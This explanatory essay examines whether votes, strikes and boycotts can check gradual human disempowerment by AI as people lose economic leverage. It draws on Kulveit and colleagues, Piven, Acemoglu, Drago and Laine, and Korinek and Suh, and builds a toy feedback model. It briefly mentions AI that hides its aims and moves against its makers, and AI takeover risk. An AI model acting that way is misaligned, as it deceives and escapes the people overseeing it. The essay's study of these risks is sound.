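# Do the checks on human disempowerment by AI weaken as people lose leverage?

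## What keeps AI from displacing people too far, and what does it draw on?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace people in them, without any sudden takeover. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) set out the version of the idea that people now debate. Its six authors circulated a first version in January 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, published it that July as a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment.

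People can lose influence to AI without any system seizing control. Every system may do what its owner asked, while people lose influence because AI becomes the cheaper or better choice for one job after another, including advising, deciding and persuading. Accounts of AI catastrophe more often describe a machine that outgrows its makers, hides its aims and moves against them.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a briefing by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sketches how this could go. A financial firm installs trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians take on AI advisers to help them win elections. Both benefit, so their rivals follow. Later, a company's board tries to go against its AI's advice, and the share price drops because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials discover that they no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change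 them. Nobody has voted to hand over the company or the country. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what control means at scales up to the whole of humanity, describes the process as an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational for whoever makes them.

### Why societies serve people at all

Economies and governments do plenty of harm, such as the wars and pollution that 80,000 Hours mentions, but over the long run people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. Kulveit and colleagues find two kinds of cause, explicit and implicit, that have kept these systems roughly aligned with human interests. People exert explicit influence by voting and choosing what to buy. The implicit kind works even when nobody is trying to control anything. Because armies need soldiers, factories need workers and treasuries need wages to tax, even rulers and owners who care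 nothing for the public have to keep enough people alive, trained and willing to work or fight.

A strike is both an explicit and an implicit control. Walking out is as deliberate as voting, but it hurts the employer only because the employer needs the workers. This raises the question of how far every other explicit control also depends on the implicit one.

AI most directly affects the implicit kind. If machines do the work and taxes on their owners' profits fund the state, rulers and owners lose a self-interested reason to look after people.

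Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, possibly richer than today, but have less say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot secure their basic needs. People with a comfortable income and no influence have less reason to protest than hungry people do, and by the time their income is in danger they may have little leverage left. 80,000 Hours points out in a briefing that some versions could even pass for a utopia, with contented people in a society that benevolent AI systems manage, though it says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are.

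Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would resist being disempowered. He thinks Kulveit and his co-authors trace only the feedback that worsens disempowerment and omit the feedback that would restrain it, so that society seems to slide passively toward catastrophe. His argument has some historical support. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. For present-day resistance, he points to strikes over AI in the creative industries, hunger strikes, and people who deliberately poison training data. He also thinks that the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may organize better than earlier displaced workers did.

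He does concede that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and he does not think today's protests are large enough to halt the spread of AI. His charge of omission goes a little too far, because the lay summary of *Position* does address whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. It answers "not necessarily", arguing that the feedback that has so far favored people starts to break down once AI has begun to displace them. Both sides accept that people push back, but they disagree about whether this will keep working.

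### The counter-forces as loops

A counter-force here is anything that pushes back when AI displaces people. Three matter most: public backlash that leads to regulation through elections, the withdrawal of labor, and refusal by consumers or local communities. Each is a balancing loop, in which a change sets off a reaction that reduces the change.

The household thermostat is the usual example of feedback, and Martin (1997) explains it in *An Introduction to Feedback*, an MIT teaching text. When the room gets colder, the thermostat switches on the furnace, which heats the radiators, which warm the room until the thermostat switches the furnace off. Martin contrasts this with a person who responds to the cold by putting on a sweater, which doesn't change the temperature of the room.

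Public anger about AI can limit the displacement that caused it, but only if every step between the anger and the decisions of employers or lawmakers works. If the anger ends in grumbling, or in a petition that no employer or lawmaker has to answer, it may relieve the people who feel it without changing anything about their jobs.

A loop can also be complete but too weak. A furnace made for a small apartment could run all night in a warehouse and still leave it cold. The systems scientist Donella Meadows listed twelve places to intervene in a system. One is the strength of balancing loops relative to the impacts they have to correct, and another is the length of delays relative to the speed of change. Four years between elections is a long delay if employers can replace a whole department in one year.

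**Votes.** When AI displaces people, they and others who fear they are next grow angry and vote differently. The new lawmakers write rules that slow the displacement. This check depends on leverage, the ability to make others give way because they would lose something by refusing, at two steps. The first is getting the rules written, and there the right to vote is enough, because lawmakers who refuse can lose office. The second is making the rules work, which is harder. Somebody has to enforce them against firms that would profit from breaking them, and keep them in force while those firms lobby for repeal. A government has more reason to do this if it relies on the public for taxes, soldiers and work. This is economic leverage, which people have because others need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or customers.

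**Strikes** can slow displacement. After a firm brings in AI, or announces that it will, its workers organize and stop work, the firm loses money, and management signs limits on the use of AI. The workers' leverage is purely economic, since it depends on the stoppage losing the firm money. If production carries on without them, the strike no longer works as a check, however angry or united they are.

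The American sociologist Frances Fox Piven has spent much of her career on this link. Piven (2008), in the *American Sociological Review*, defines power as the ability to sway what others do even when they resist, and asks why people who lack wealth, office and weapons ever win anything. Her answer is that people at the top rely on the cooperation of the people below them, who can withdraw it. She calls this interdependent power. The mass strikes of the 1930s, for instance, won American workers the basic framework of their industrial relations. Sociologists' lists of the resources that give a person power, such as money, prestige, expertise and arms, do not explain such wins, because people at the top of society hold most of those resources.

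In an interview with *Global Dialogue*, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, she illustrates this with maids and nannies. They have little money and even less status, but if they stay home, the lawyers, accountants and managers who employ them may not get to work either. The example is relevant here because the nanny's power lasts only as long as the lawyer has no other way to get the child looked after.

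**Refusal by consumers and communities.** Customers stop buying from a company that has replaced its staff, or residents refuse to have a data center next door. The company loses sales or time, and it slows down or changes its plans. Leverage is again what turns the refusal into a loss for the company, but the two groups need different kinds. Customers need money to spend, which for most people means wages, and the company has to sell to the public, since a boycott does little to a firm whose buyers are other firms. Residents need either planning rules that give them a say or the ability to obstruct the project.

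People without jobs can still gain leverage by getting in the way. Piven cites the *piqueteros* of Argentina, unemployed workers who had no labor to withhold and blocked roads instead. By her account, they forced the government to start the first unemployment subsidies in Latin American history. They had leverage because other people needed the roads. The same reasoning applies to other refusals listed in a *Logos* review of her book *Challenging Authority*: soldiers who will not fight, tenants who withhold rent, students who stay out of class and protesters who lie down on the highway. Some of these depend on people being useful to the economy, but others would work for anyone who can obstruct something important, at least until the obstruction is cleared.

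Piven writes that even the limited gains of protest movements have been whittled back once the protests subsided. She takes this as further evidence that the movements had won those gains.

### Formal and underlying power

The loop that runs through elections combines two kinds of power that Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) distinguish in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, as other political economists do. Formal (*de jure*) power is given by rules, and includes the right to vote and the authority that a constitutional monarchy moves from the king to a parliament. Underlying (*de facto*) power is the ability to strike, revolt, pay or coerce, which does not come from rules. Medieval peasants had no formal power, yet they sometimes managed to rise together. In his recent course notes, *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, Acemoglu (2026) builds on the same point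 with a model of undemocratic politics in which citizens whom the rules shut out still have influence, because the elite has to reckon with unrest and revolution.

Underlying power often decides whether anyone obeys the rules. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of Chile, where in 1973 the army was strong enough to overrule the constitution. It overthrew the elected government of Salvador Allende and reversed his land reform and nationalization of industry.

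Acemoglu and colleagues give two sources of underlying power. A group has to be able to act together even though each member would rather let the others take the risks, and it needs economic resources. The importance of resources was clear in the seventeenth century, when Atlantic trade enriched a broad class of English merchants. Most of them sided with Parliament against the king in the Civil War, and their money helped Parliament build its army. In Spain and Portugal, the crown kept control of the trade and took most of the early profits with its allies, so no group there grew strong enough to limit the monarchy.

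The English merchants gained underlying power first and used it to obtain formal power. Displacement by AI could reverse the first step. People whose work no longer earns much would lose underlying power but keep their formal power, the vote, on paper. This theory gives little indication of how much they would lose, because it largely leaves out the other source of underlying power, collective action. Acemoglu and colleagues set that aside because, they say, nobody yet has a satisfactory account of when groups manage it. Poor people, such as the peasants, have acted collectively before.

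Votes, strikes and boycotts depend on people's leverage, and a good part of that leverage comes from the work that AI would take over. A thermostat doesn't have this problem, because the furnace's oil supply doesn't depend on how warm the room is. If displacement also reduces people's leverage, can these checks still limit it?

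## Why might these checks weaken as they are needed more?

People who make the dependence argument expect these checks to work for a while and then give out, because displacement by AI uses up the leverage behind them. The argument has six premises, most of them empirical:

1. Employers and governments give way to votes, strikes and refusals only if ignoring them would be costly. (Mostly conceptual, since that is what leverage means, although people in power sometimes give way out of conscience.)
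2. Much of people's leverage is economic, which means that it comes from being needed. (Empirical.)
3. As AI takes over people's work, others need them less. (Empirical, and a forecast.)
4. Laws, customs and other kinds of leverage do not make up for the loss. (Empirical.)
5. The will to resist does not grow fast enough to make up for it either. (Empirical.)
6. The pressure to replace people with AI does not let up. (Empirical.)

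If all six are true, pushback eventually shrinks while displacement goes on, and the checks fail when people need them most.

When people lose leverage, their pushback weakens only if leverage falls proportionally faster than their will to resist grows. The force of a strike, for example, depends on both how many workers join and how much each absence costs the employer. If AI halves the cost of each absence but anger about AI doubles the number of workers who walk out, the employer loses as much as before. The argument's proponents say much more about why leverage would fall than about whether anger could grow faster than leverage falls.

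### Why others would need people less

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on how AI might affect ordinary people's place in society, gives two reasons why states and companies look after people. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they have power because they can vote leaders out or threaten to overthrow them. Productive citizens who can vote have bargaining power, which they sometimes use to get things that cost the state money.

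Companies do something similar. Silicon Valley firms have given their programmers stock options, free meals and a laundry service. They offered perks like laundry because programmers were scarce and could leave for a competitor, not because the perks multiplied revenue. Drago and Laine add in a footnote that this was true at least until AI became good at programming.

Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for powerful organizations losing their incentive to invest in people once general AI can do their work. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse by their people than countries with more diverse economies. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because oil runs out and still takes people to pump, whereas AI and robots could also replace soldiers and officials.

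Drago and Laine consider the objection that some jobs are safe because customers want a human, as most parents would want a human teacher. They accept that parents would still want one, but doubt that anyone would keep paying for schools whose pupils will never earn a taxable wage.

We can partly measure how much others need people today. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and that pay for labor has stayed at around 60 percent of it for over a century. Drago and Laine report that taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, and they would take a large rise in that share as a sign that the curse had begun. By these measures, rich economies still depended mostly on human workers and customers when the essays came out. The premise that others will need people less is a prediction about how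 these figures will change.

If it comes true, strikes and boycotts would weaken together. Kulveit and colleagues list another check, people's choice to work in some industries and avoid others. That would weaken too, because a company with a bad reputation could staff itself with AI workers.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three hundred years because freedom, private property and self-determination were the most effective way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. He thinks that once AI has overtaken people, countries that still let them take a meaningful part in decisions will probably be at a disadvantage against countries that don't.

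Drago and Laine give an older, military example. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield and everyone else. Ironworking later made it possible to arm much of the population. Mass infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread out, and economic inequality fell. Ironworking increased rulers' need for ordinary people, who gained from it, but AI could have the opposite effect.

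These histories make it plausible that being useful has protected people, but we can't infer from them how much protection would remain if people were no longer useful. Drago and Laine name two other reasons why life improved, which are the moral and political changes that followed the Enlightenment and the wealth and technology that made it affordable to help the poor. They regard incentives as the strongest influence in the long run, though not an absolute one. Nobody has observed a modern society that needed almost none of its people, as Kulveit and colleagues point out when they explain why the protection is so easy to overlook.

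The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with their conclusion, but in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he questions whether paying taxes has much to do with being represented. He recalls Mitt Romney's remarks as a presidential candidate about the 47 percent of Americans who, Romney said, paid no income tax, though they could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks people's influence depends on what they could do if the government ignored them, such as strike, rebel, vote or not be there to do the work. If he is right, a state that moved from taxing wages to taxing AI profits might not become much less responsive for that reason alone. Automating the work itself, and the police and army, would matter more.

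### Could the state or the law make up for the loss?

If workers lose their bargaining power, voters might still get the government to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues are skeptical, because the economy, the state and culture can corrupt one another as easily as they can keep one another in check. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking. Firms that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same for AI, and the more people they replaced, the more money they would have to spend on that influence.

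A government that does step in may also create a new dependence, a problem that Kulveit and colleagues call "shifting the burden". Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes the profits and pays everyone an income. People could live on this, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would lose their economic leverage over the state and the state would gain economic leverage over them.

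They see the same difficulty when governments protect the public from manipulative AI-made media. To do this well, officials need the authority to decide what people may publish, but that authority makes it harder for voters to hold them to account. Giving voters more direct control over the state would make it more responsive, but would also expose it to any influence AI had on public opinion.

These problems don't make redistribution a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue, and people with a secure income are often freer to protest than people looking for their next meal. The worry is that if every other check failed, people would depend entirely on the welfare office and its reasons for continuing to pay them.

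Rules that limit AI directly have a different weakness. They require people to give up something valuable, such as cheaper services or faster growth, and the more people give up, the more a firm can gain by getting around the rules. A country that holds back also risks falling behind one that doesn't. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones. Mowshowitz similarly doubts social norms against handing too much to AI, because people would need to see who was breaking the norm and have enough leverage to punish them.

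When everything else fails, people can revolt. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and Kulveit and colleagues explain that this protects the public in two ways. A government can't do too much harm to the communities its soldiers come from, and individual soldiers can refuse an order. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both protections, and might let a state break up unrest before it put any pressure on the government.

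Drago and Laine accept that the threat of revolt has led some autocrats to build welfare states, including most of the Gulf monarchies. They don't think this threat would work as well against a state with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every serious threat early and might have cheap autonomous drones for the rest. They also doubt that such concessions last, because a ruler who pays people off while they are dangerous has no other reason to invest in them and can return to repression later. They conclude that autocracies with labor-replacing AI would succumb to the intelligence curse and that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping it. Even in democracies, they don't expect better institutions to be enough by themselves, because the curse may start to take effect while people are still building them.

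The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals, even though a single person has almost no bargaining power against a united society. He expects competing AI systems to check one another similarly. Mowshowitz replies that people can lose control without anyone colluding. Each company and government hands decisions to AI because its rivals do, so people lose their say one organization at a time.

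This is a fair account of what Kulveit and colleagues claim, but Cowen's observation still matters for the dependence argument. If an individual worker is fairly safe today with hardly any leverage of his own, something else must be protecting him. He is protected partly because employers compete for workers like him, which gives him leverage he shares with millions of others. AI could take that leverage away. Law and habit may also protect him, and they might continue to do so after the shared leverage is gone.

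### Would anger grow fast enough?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice the process and stop it, mostly because coordinating is difficult. Companies that replace people grow richer, and they can spend some of the money persuading voters and lawmakers that the replacement is good, which allows them to replace more people. AI may also give governments and firms more influence over what people believe. So people may not become more willing to resist as the damage grows.

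Duvenaud thinks that people could see the problem clearly and still fail to stop it. He compares it to a world war that everyone can see coming, where efforts to prevent the war contribute to it. He also gives the example of a company that becomes more bureaucratic every year even though everybody in it knows this is happening. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who thinks we can't pause AI development should not count on us stopping the use of AI across whole economies, because a pause would involve a fairly small number of developers, while stopping its use would require rules for nearly everyone.

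Duvenaud does expect people to be angry. In excerpts that Rob Wiblin published from their interview, he predicts that every politician will promise to protect jobs from AI but none will have a workable way to do it, because any party in power will face the same competitive pressure. He expects frustrated voters to choose someone who promises more, then be frustrated again. He says little about which policies would fail or why. His main comparison is that nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. That suggests governments keep some matters away from voters, but it doesn't show that voters who did get a say would be powerless.

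He also expects unemployed people to have far more time for politics. If a basic income is their only income, they can increase it only by campaigning, and many would become something like full-time activists. He argues that today's governments can tolerate people who block roads because most citizens have jobs and responsibilities and can't do it all day. If 30 or 40 percent of the population were free to do so, the state would have to crack down or collapse.

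Wiblin noted that people would lose their political power, yet have more time than ever to make trouble and AI to help them do it. Duvenaud agreed, and said that their effectiveness as activists would provoke the crackdown. Governments have also had to let people move about freely because they needed them to get to work, and that reason for restraint would disappear.

In the dependence argument, protest fails because nobody has to care about it. In Duvenaud's scenario it also fails, but because it is so effective that the government suppresses it. Suppression requires somebody or something that will carry it out, so the order in which AI takes over different jobs could be decisive. If AI has replaced the accountants but not the police, officers sent to clear a road may find their own relatives among the protesters and refuse.

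The activists might also work against each other. If the total spent on basic incomes is fixed, more for one group means less for another. Duvenaud compares the claimants to baby birds cheeping for the same food, but he concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, since people could join together and win a larger total for everyone.

His greatest hope is AI that really serves the person using it. It could warn people that they were losing influence, advise them how to vote and help them organize. But coordination might remain hard even with good advice, and a government is unlikely to tolerate AI that helps citizens organize effectively against it. Officials might keep the full versions for themselves and allow the public only restricted ones.

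Duvenaud says people have a lot of influence now but are not very good at coordinating. He expects their influence to fall over time and their ability to coordinate to improve, and says it is not at all clear which change will win out. His overall forecast sounds less cautious. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, but that figure also covers faster disasters, such as an AI takeover or a coup.

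### A small model

A little mathematics shows how much depends on these relative speeds. The model below is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers are not estimates of anything in the world. Let D be the share of people's leverage that they have lost, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). Competition pushes D up at a steady rate p, and k is the strength of people's reaction. D then changes over time at the rate

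dD/dt = p − kD(1 − D)

The term after the minus sign, kD(1 − D), represents resistance. It includes D because people have more reason to resist the more they have lost, and 1 − D because they can resist only with the leverage they still have. Resistance is therefore zero when D is 0, because people have no reason to resist, and when D is 1, because they have no means to.

Resistance is therefore strongest at D = 0.5, where it equals k/4. Before that point, each further loss increases the will to resist by a larger proportion than it reduces leverage, so resistance grows. After that point the reverse is true, and resistance shrinks.

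If k is 1, resistance can never exceed 0.25. If the push starts at 0.16, D rises at first, because nobody is resisting yet, and stops at 0.2, where resistance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and cancels the push. The check still works if a sudden wave of layoffs raises D to 0.6, because resistance then rises to 0.24, which is more than the push, and D returns to 0.2.

But 0.8 × 0.2 is also 0.16, so the two forces balance again at D = 0.8, which is a tipping point. If D is just below 0.8, people still slowly recover their position, but if it is just above, resistance is weaker than the push and keeps weakening as D climbs to 1. Nothing dramatic happens at the tipping point because D is barely moving there. Mowshowitz makes a related distinction between the moment when humanity has no way out and the later moment when the catastrophe happens.

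Suppose the push is instead 0.26, slightly more than the strongest resistance people can offer. D never settles, but it slows so much in the middle that it seems to. It rises at 0.26 per unit of time at first, but at only 0.01 when it reaches 0.5. If one unit of time were a year, people would lose all their leverage in about 27 years, and D would be between 0.4 and 0.6 for nearly 16 of them.

Ten years into those 16, an observer could reasonably conclude that the backlash had worked, because AI had displaced people quickly, they had fought back, and little had changed for a decade. Yet once D passed 0.6, people would lose the rest of their leverage in about six years. If the push had been 0.24 instead of 0.26, the observer would have been right, and D would have settled at 0.4. A long stall is therefore weak evidence for either view unless we also know whether resistance is getting stronger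 or weaker.

### What if some leverage survives?

So far the model assumes that people without economic leverage have no leverage at all. That is too strong. Piven's unemployed Argentines had no labor to withhold, and they won concessions by blocking roads. A vote may also count for something in a state that doesn't need the voter. The surviving share, s, is the part of a counter-force's strength that would remain if people had no economic leverage left. With D now standing for the loss of economic leverage only, resistance becomes

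kD[s + (1 − s)(1 − D)]

The part in square brackets still starts at 1 but falls only to s when D reaches 1. Small values of s make a large difference. In the table, k stays at 1 and each run starts with D at 0.

| Push (p) | Surviving share (s) | Where the loss settles | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.24 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.26 | 0 | nowhere; people lose everything | none, since no starting point is safe |
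| 0.26 | 0.1 | about 0.42 | about 0.70 |
| 0.26 | 0.3 | about 0.34 | none, since the loss always falls back |

With a push of 0.26, people lose everything if none of the counter-force's strength would survive. If a tenth would survive, D settles near 0.42, but a shock that raised it above 0.70 would still make the loss permanent. If three tenths would survive, D settles near 0.34, and no shock of any size can make the loss permanent.

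When people have no economic leverage left, resistance equals k times s, so complete loss is impossible if ks exceeds p. With k at 1 and p at 0.26, any surviving share s above 0.26 is enough to prevent it. If s is at least one half, resistance never declines, however much economic leverage people lose. Anger then keeps up with lost leverage, contrary to the dependence argument's premise, so the argument fails even if AI takes every job.

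The worried and skeptical camps disagree about all three quantities. The worried camp thinks the push, p, is strong because competition punishes anyone who holds back, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to get stronger as the firms behind it gain influence. People who expect businesses to adopt AI slowly are assuming a lower p. Jedlička's view that threatened professionals will organize well implies that k is high. Duvenaud describes frustrated voters whose anger never turns into policy, which implies that k is low.

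These writers disagree most clearly about how much of the checks' strength would survive if people lost their leverage. Mowshowitz puts the share close to zero, since he expects AI systems to end up with all the leverage. Drago and Laine would put it close to zero in an autocracy and somewhat higher in a strong democracy. Skeptics who trust constitutions, courts or the goodwill of whoever is in charge in effect think it is large.

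The remedies differ in which of the three quantities they change. Taxing AI or limiting its use lowers p, and so does the technology Drago and Laine favor, which makes workers more productive without replacing them. Organizing a union raises k. A guarantee that people would keep even if nobody needed their work raises s. Lowering the push can keep D down without any surviving share, but only while the push stays low, which may be why Kulveit and colleagues call limits on AI stopgaps.

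### What the model leaves out

In the model, people react at once, but real strikes take months to organize and elections may be years apart. Prompt resistance would stop the mild push of 0.16 at D = 0.2. If nobody resisted, D would reach the tipping point of 0.8 after five units of time. A reaction that began after that would come too late, although the same reaction would have been strong enough at the start.

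The model also assumes that the push, p, is steady, and there is little reason to expect that of AI. Suppose p rises slowly from 0.16. The level at which D settles rises from 0.2 toward 0.5, then disappears when p passes 0.25. The longer people wait after that, the further they have to lower p. Lowering it to slightly below 0.25 is enough if they act when D is 0.5, but if they wait until D is 0.7, they have to lower it below 0.21, and they have less leverage to do so. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds among the research questions they consider fundamental. The model can illustrate what a threshold would look like, but it can't be used to determine whether a real one exists or where it is.

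Other omissions make the model's predictions too pessimistic. In the model, people resist only what has already happened to them, but workers also fight what they expect to happen, so their resistance can start while their leverage is still high. The value of k would rise over time if people coordinated better, as Duvenaud hopes AI advisers might help them do, and fall if there were a crackdown of the kind he fears.

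Finally, the model uses a single D for everybody. An average loss of one half could mean that all workers have lost half their leverage, or that half of them have lost all of it while the others, such as electricians, nurses and dockworkers, have lost none. Workers who kept their leverage could still stop a great deal of economic activity by striking, and displacement elsewhere might even make them harder to do without. The model doesn't address whether they would strike on behalf of people who had already lost their jobs.

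## Do strikes lose force when AI can do the work?

During a strike, the employer loses output and the workers lose pay, and the side that can least afford to continue gives way. AI that can do the strikers' work reduces the employer's loss but not the workers'. However, AI often does only part of a job, and in that case the strike's force depends on whether that part is useful without the rest.

An imaginary insurance firm has 1,000 workers who each earn $300 a day. If they all strike, the firm loses $1 million a day and the workers lose $300,000 a day in wages. The firm then brings in AI that does 80 percent of the work, and keeps 200 people for the rest. The AI might settle four claims in five from start to finish and leave the fifth to people. Or it might do four fifths of the work on every claim, while a person still has to check and approve each one.

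| | Workers | Firm's loss per day | Loss per striker per day | Days until the firm has lost $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 20 |
| AI settles 80% of claims alone | 200 | $200,000 | $1,000 | 100 |
| Every claim needs a person | 200 | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | 20 |

If AI settles most claims alone, the workers who keep their jobs lose leverage, even though each striker still costs the firm $1,000 a day. During a strike, the firm goes on earning from the 80 percent of its business that AI handles, so it can hold out five times as long, while the strikers still have to pay rent. If management is prepared to lose $20 million before it gives in, the strikers have to stay out for 100 days instead of 20.

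If every claim needs a person, a strike by 200 people can do the damage that used to take 1,000. The strikers may win a lot, though not necessarily for the 800 who have gone. Their power to strike also gives the firm a strong reason to automate the last fifth of the work, because a strike would then cost it nothing. Leverage can therefore concentrate among fewer workers, who may feel stronger than ever shortly before they lose it.

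The firm also weighs its losses against the cost of what the strikers want. Suppose all 1,000 workers are still employed and demand a promise that AI will not replace any of them. If AI could do 800 of their jobs for next to nothing, keeping those 800 workers would cost the firm $240,000 a day, or $60 million over a year of 250 working days. Management would rather accept a stoppage of nearly three months than make that promise for one year. The more jobs AI can do, the more such a promise costs, so workers need a more damaging strike to win it.

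### Wages can rise before they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out what would happen to wages in an economy where the product requires every task, as in the case where every claim needs a person. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can do. They split work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

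Automation then pushes wages both up and down. Machines produce more of what they are good at, which makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. But the workers they replace compete with the people already doing those tasks. Investment in more machines helps wages, because the extra output needs more human work to complete it. The net effect on wages therefore depends on whether investment keeps up with automation.

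Korinek and Suh simulated four futures, all starting from an economy where workers receive 66 percent of income. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows at about 2 percent a year and wages rise with it indefinitely. If machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth future, automation advances in a burst and then slowly. Wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make workers scarce again. Korinek also stresses in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may fall even if full automation never arrives.

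A wage collapse here means that a worker earns no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. That might still be a good income. In another version of the model, AI also speeds up research, and wages grow very fast even after human labor is no longer scarce. High pay is therefore poor evidence that workers could win a strike.

Nobody goes on strike in this model, but its equations can also show what a strike would cost. With the values Korinek and Suh use, and for as long as workers are scarce, output is

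Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

Here Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the quantity of machines, L is the number of people at work and A is productivity. Once there are more people than the human-only tasks require, the extra people do the same work as machines, and output is A(K + L). The middle column of the table uses the simulations' starting values, in which machines can do 61 percent of tasks. The right-hand column uses invented values for a later economy, in which machines can do 95 percent of tasks, there are nine units of machinery per unit of labor, and wages have collapsed.

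| Share of all workers on strike | Output lost at the start | Output lost later |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 4% |
| 90% | 86% | 20% |
| 99% | 98% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If only a twentieth of tasks still need a person, a strike by all workers would still stop the whole economy, even though wages have collapsed. A strike by 40 percent of workers would no longer matter much, because the other workers would leave the tasks that machines can do and take over the ones that machines can't. Workers keep their collective leverage until machines can do every task, but they can use it only if almost all of them act together, which has rarely happened.

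The calculation exaggerates how easily strikers can be replaced because it assumes anyone can do any job. A claims clerk, for example, can't operate a dockside crane. Korinek and Suh also consider workers with unequal skills. In one case, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. A strike by that small group could still be very damaging, at least until AI could do its work too.

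Governments or unions could also slow automation down. When Korinek and Suh choose the speed that makes wages grow fastest, they let automation follow the 20-year path until year 14 and then hold it back, so wages keep growing instead of collapsing. Little output is lost at first, but eventually society forgoes almost everything that full automation could have produced, so the restriction, like the insurance firm's promise, gets more expensive to keep the longer it works.

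### What strikers have won so far

To strike effectively, workers need jobs that let them stop something important in production, and enough organization to stop it together. AI threatens their position in production directly. It affects their organization less directly, for instance by shrinking a union's membership or scattering people who used to work in the same building.

Some groups have done well with only one of these advantages. Bailey (2023), in *Worker-led dissent in the age of austerity*, traced over 150 prominent worker protests in Britain between 2010 and 2019 to find which combinations of conditions were enough for workers to get what they wanted. Ordinary national disputes led by the large unions mostly were not enough. Transport workers, who can stop others from getting to work, did better, but so did local campaigns and small grassroots unions. This suggests that how workers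 organize can matter as much as where they work.

American dockworkers have both advantages. In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas, demanding higher pay and protection from automation. After three days the employers offered raises of about 62 percent over six years, and the union went back to work. The two sides didn't agree on automation until January 2025. The contract bans equipment that works without human involvement but allows some partly automated equipment, with job guarantees. The employers gave way on pay much faster than on automation. This fits the idea that a promise about automation costs employers more than a raise, though one dispute can't establish it.

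Hollywood's writers bargained over AI before it could do their jobs. They struck for 148 days in 2023, and pay and staffing were at least as important to them as AI. Under the contract they won, studios can't treat AI as a writer, can't make writers use it, and must tell them when material they receive was generated by AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The actors, who struck for 118 days that year, won rules on consent and payment for their digital replicas. They won weaker protections against wholly synthetic performers, mainly notice and a chance to bargain.

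The studios could not have finished a television season with the language models of 2023, so the writers' and actors' strikes had close to their full traditional force. The strikers won limits on AI while it was still mostly a future threat, which is evidence that workers can act early. We can infer little from it about how they would do against AI that could write the scripts.

Video-game performers came closer to that situation. They went on strike in July 2024, chiefly over AI, for more than ten months. The agreement they ratified in July 2025 requires consent and disclosure when a company uses AI to replicate them, and lets them suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. In the insurance example, such a clause would move the firm's loss back toward $1 million a day by forbidding it to use the AI that would have kept the work going. But the protection covers replicas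 of performers who have given consent, so a company that could do without any real person's voice would have less need to seek consent.

AI did not keep production going in any of these disputes. While the performers were on strike, the game *Fortnite* used an AI imitation of Darth Vader's voice, with the agreement of the late actor James Earl Jones's family. The performers' union filed a complaint, but it accused the company of replacing performers' work without bargaining over it.

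An older strike better shows what happens when machines keep a service running. In August 1983 about 675,000 American telephone workers walked out for three weeks. Automatic exchanges connected most calls by then, so callers who dialed direct noticed little, but repairs, installations and calls through an operator suffered. The unions still won raises. They had much less leverage because they could not shut down the telephones, but the company still had reason to settle, since it could not put off repairs and installations indefinitely.

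Employers have always been able to replace strikers with other people. *Pitting the Working Class against Itself* (Isaac, McKane and Jacobs, 2022) treats strikebreaking in the early American labor movement as a problem of solidarity, because strikers and strikebreakers were both workers. Picketers can persuade or shame a strikebreaker into turning back. If software replaces the strikers, picketers can't influence it this way, but they may still persuade the people who maintain it or deliver to the building.

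### Could the people who build AI stop it?

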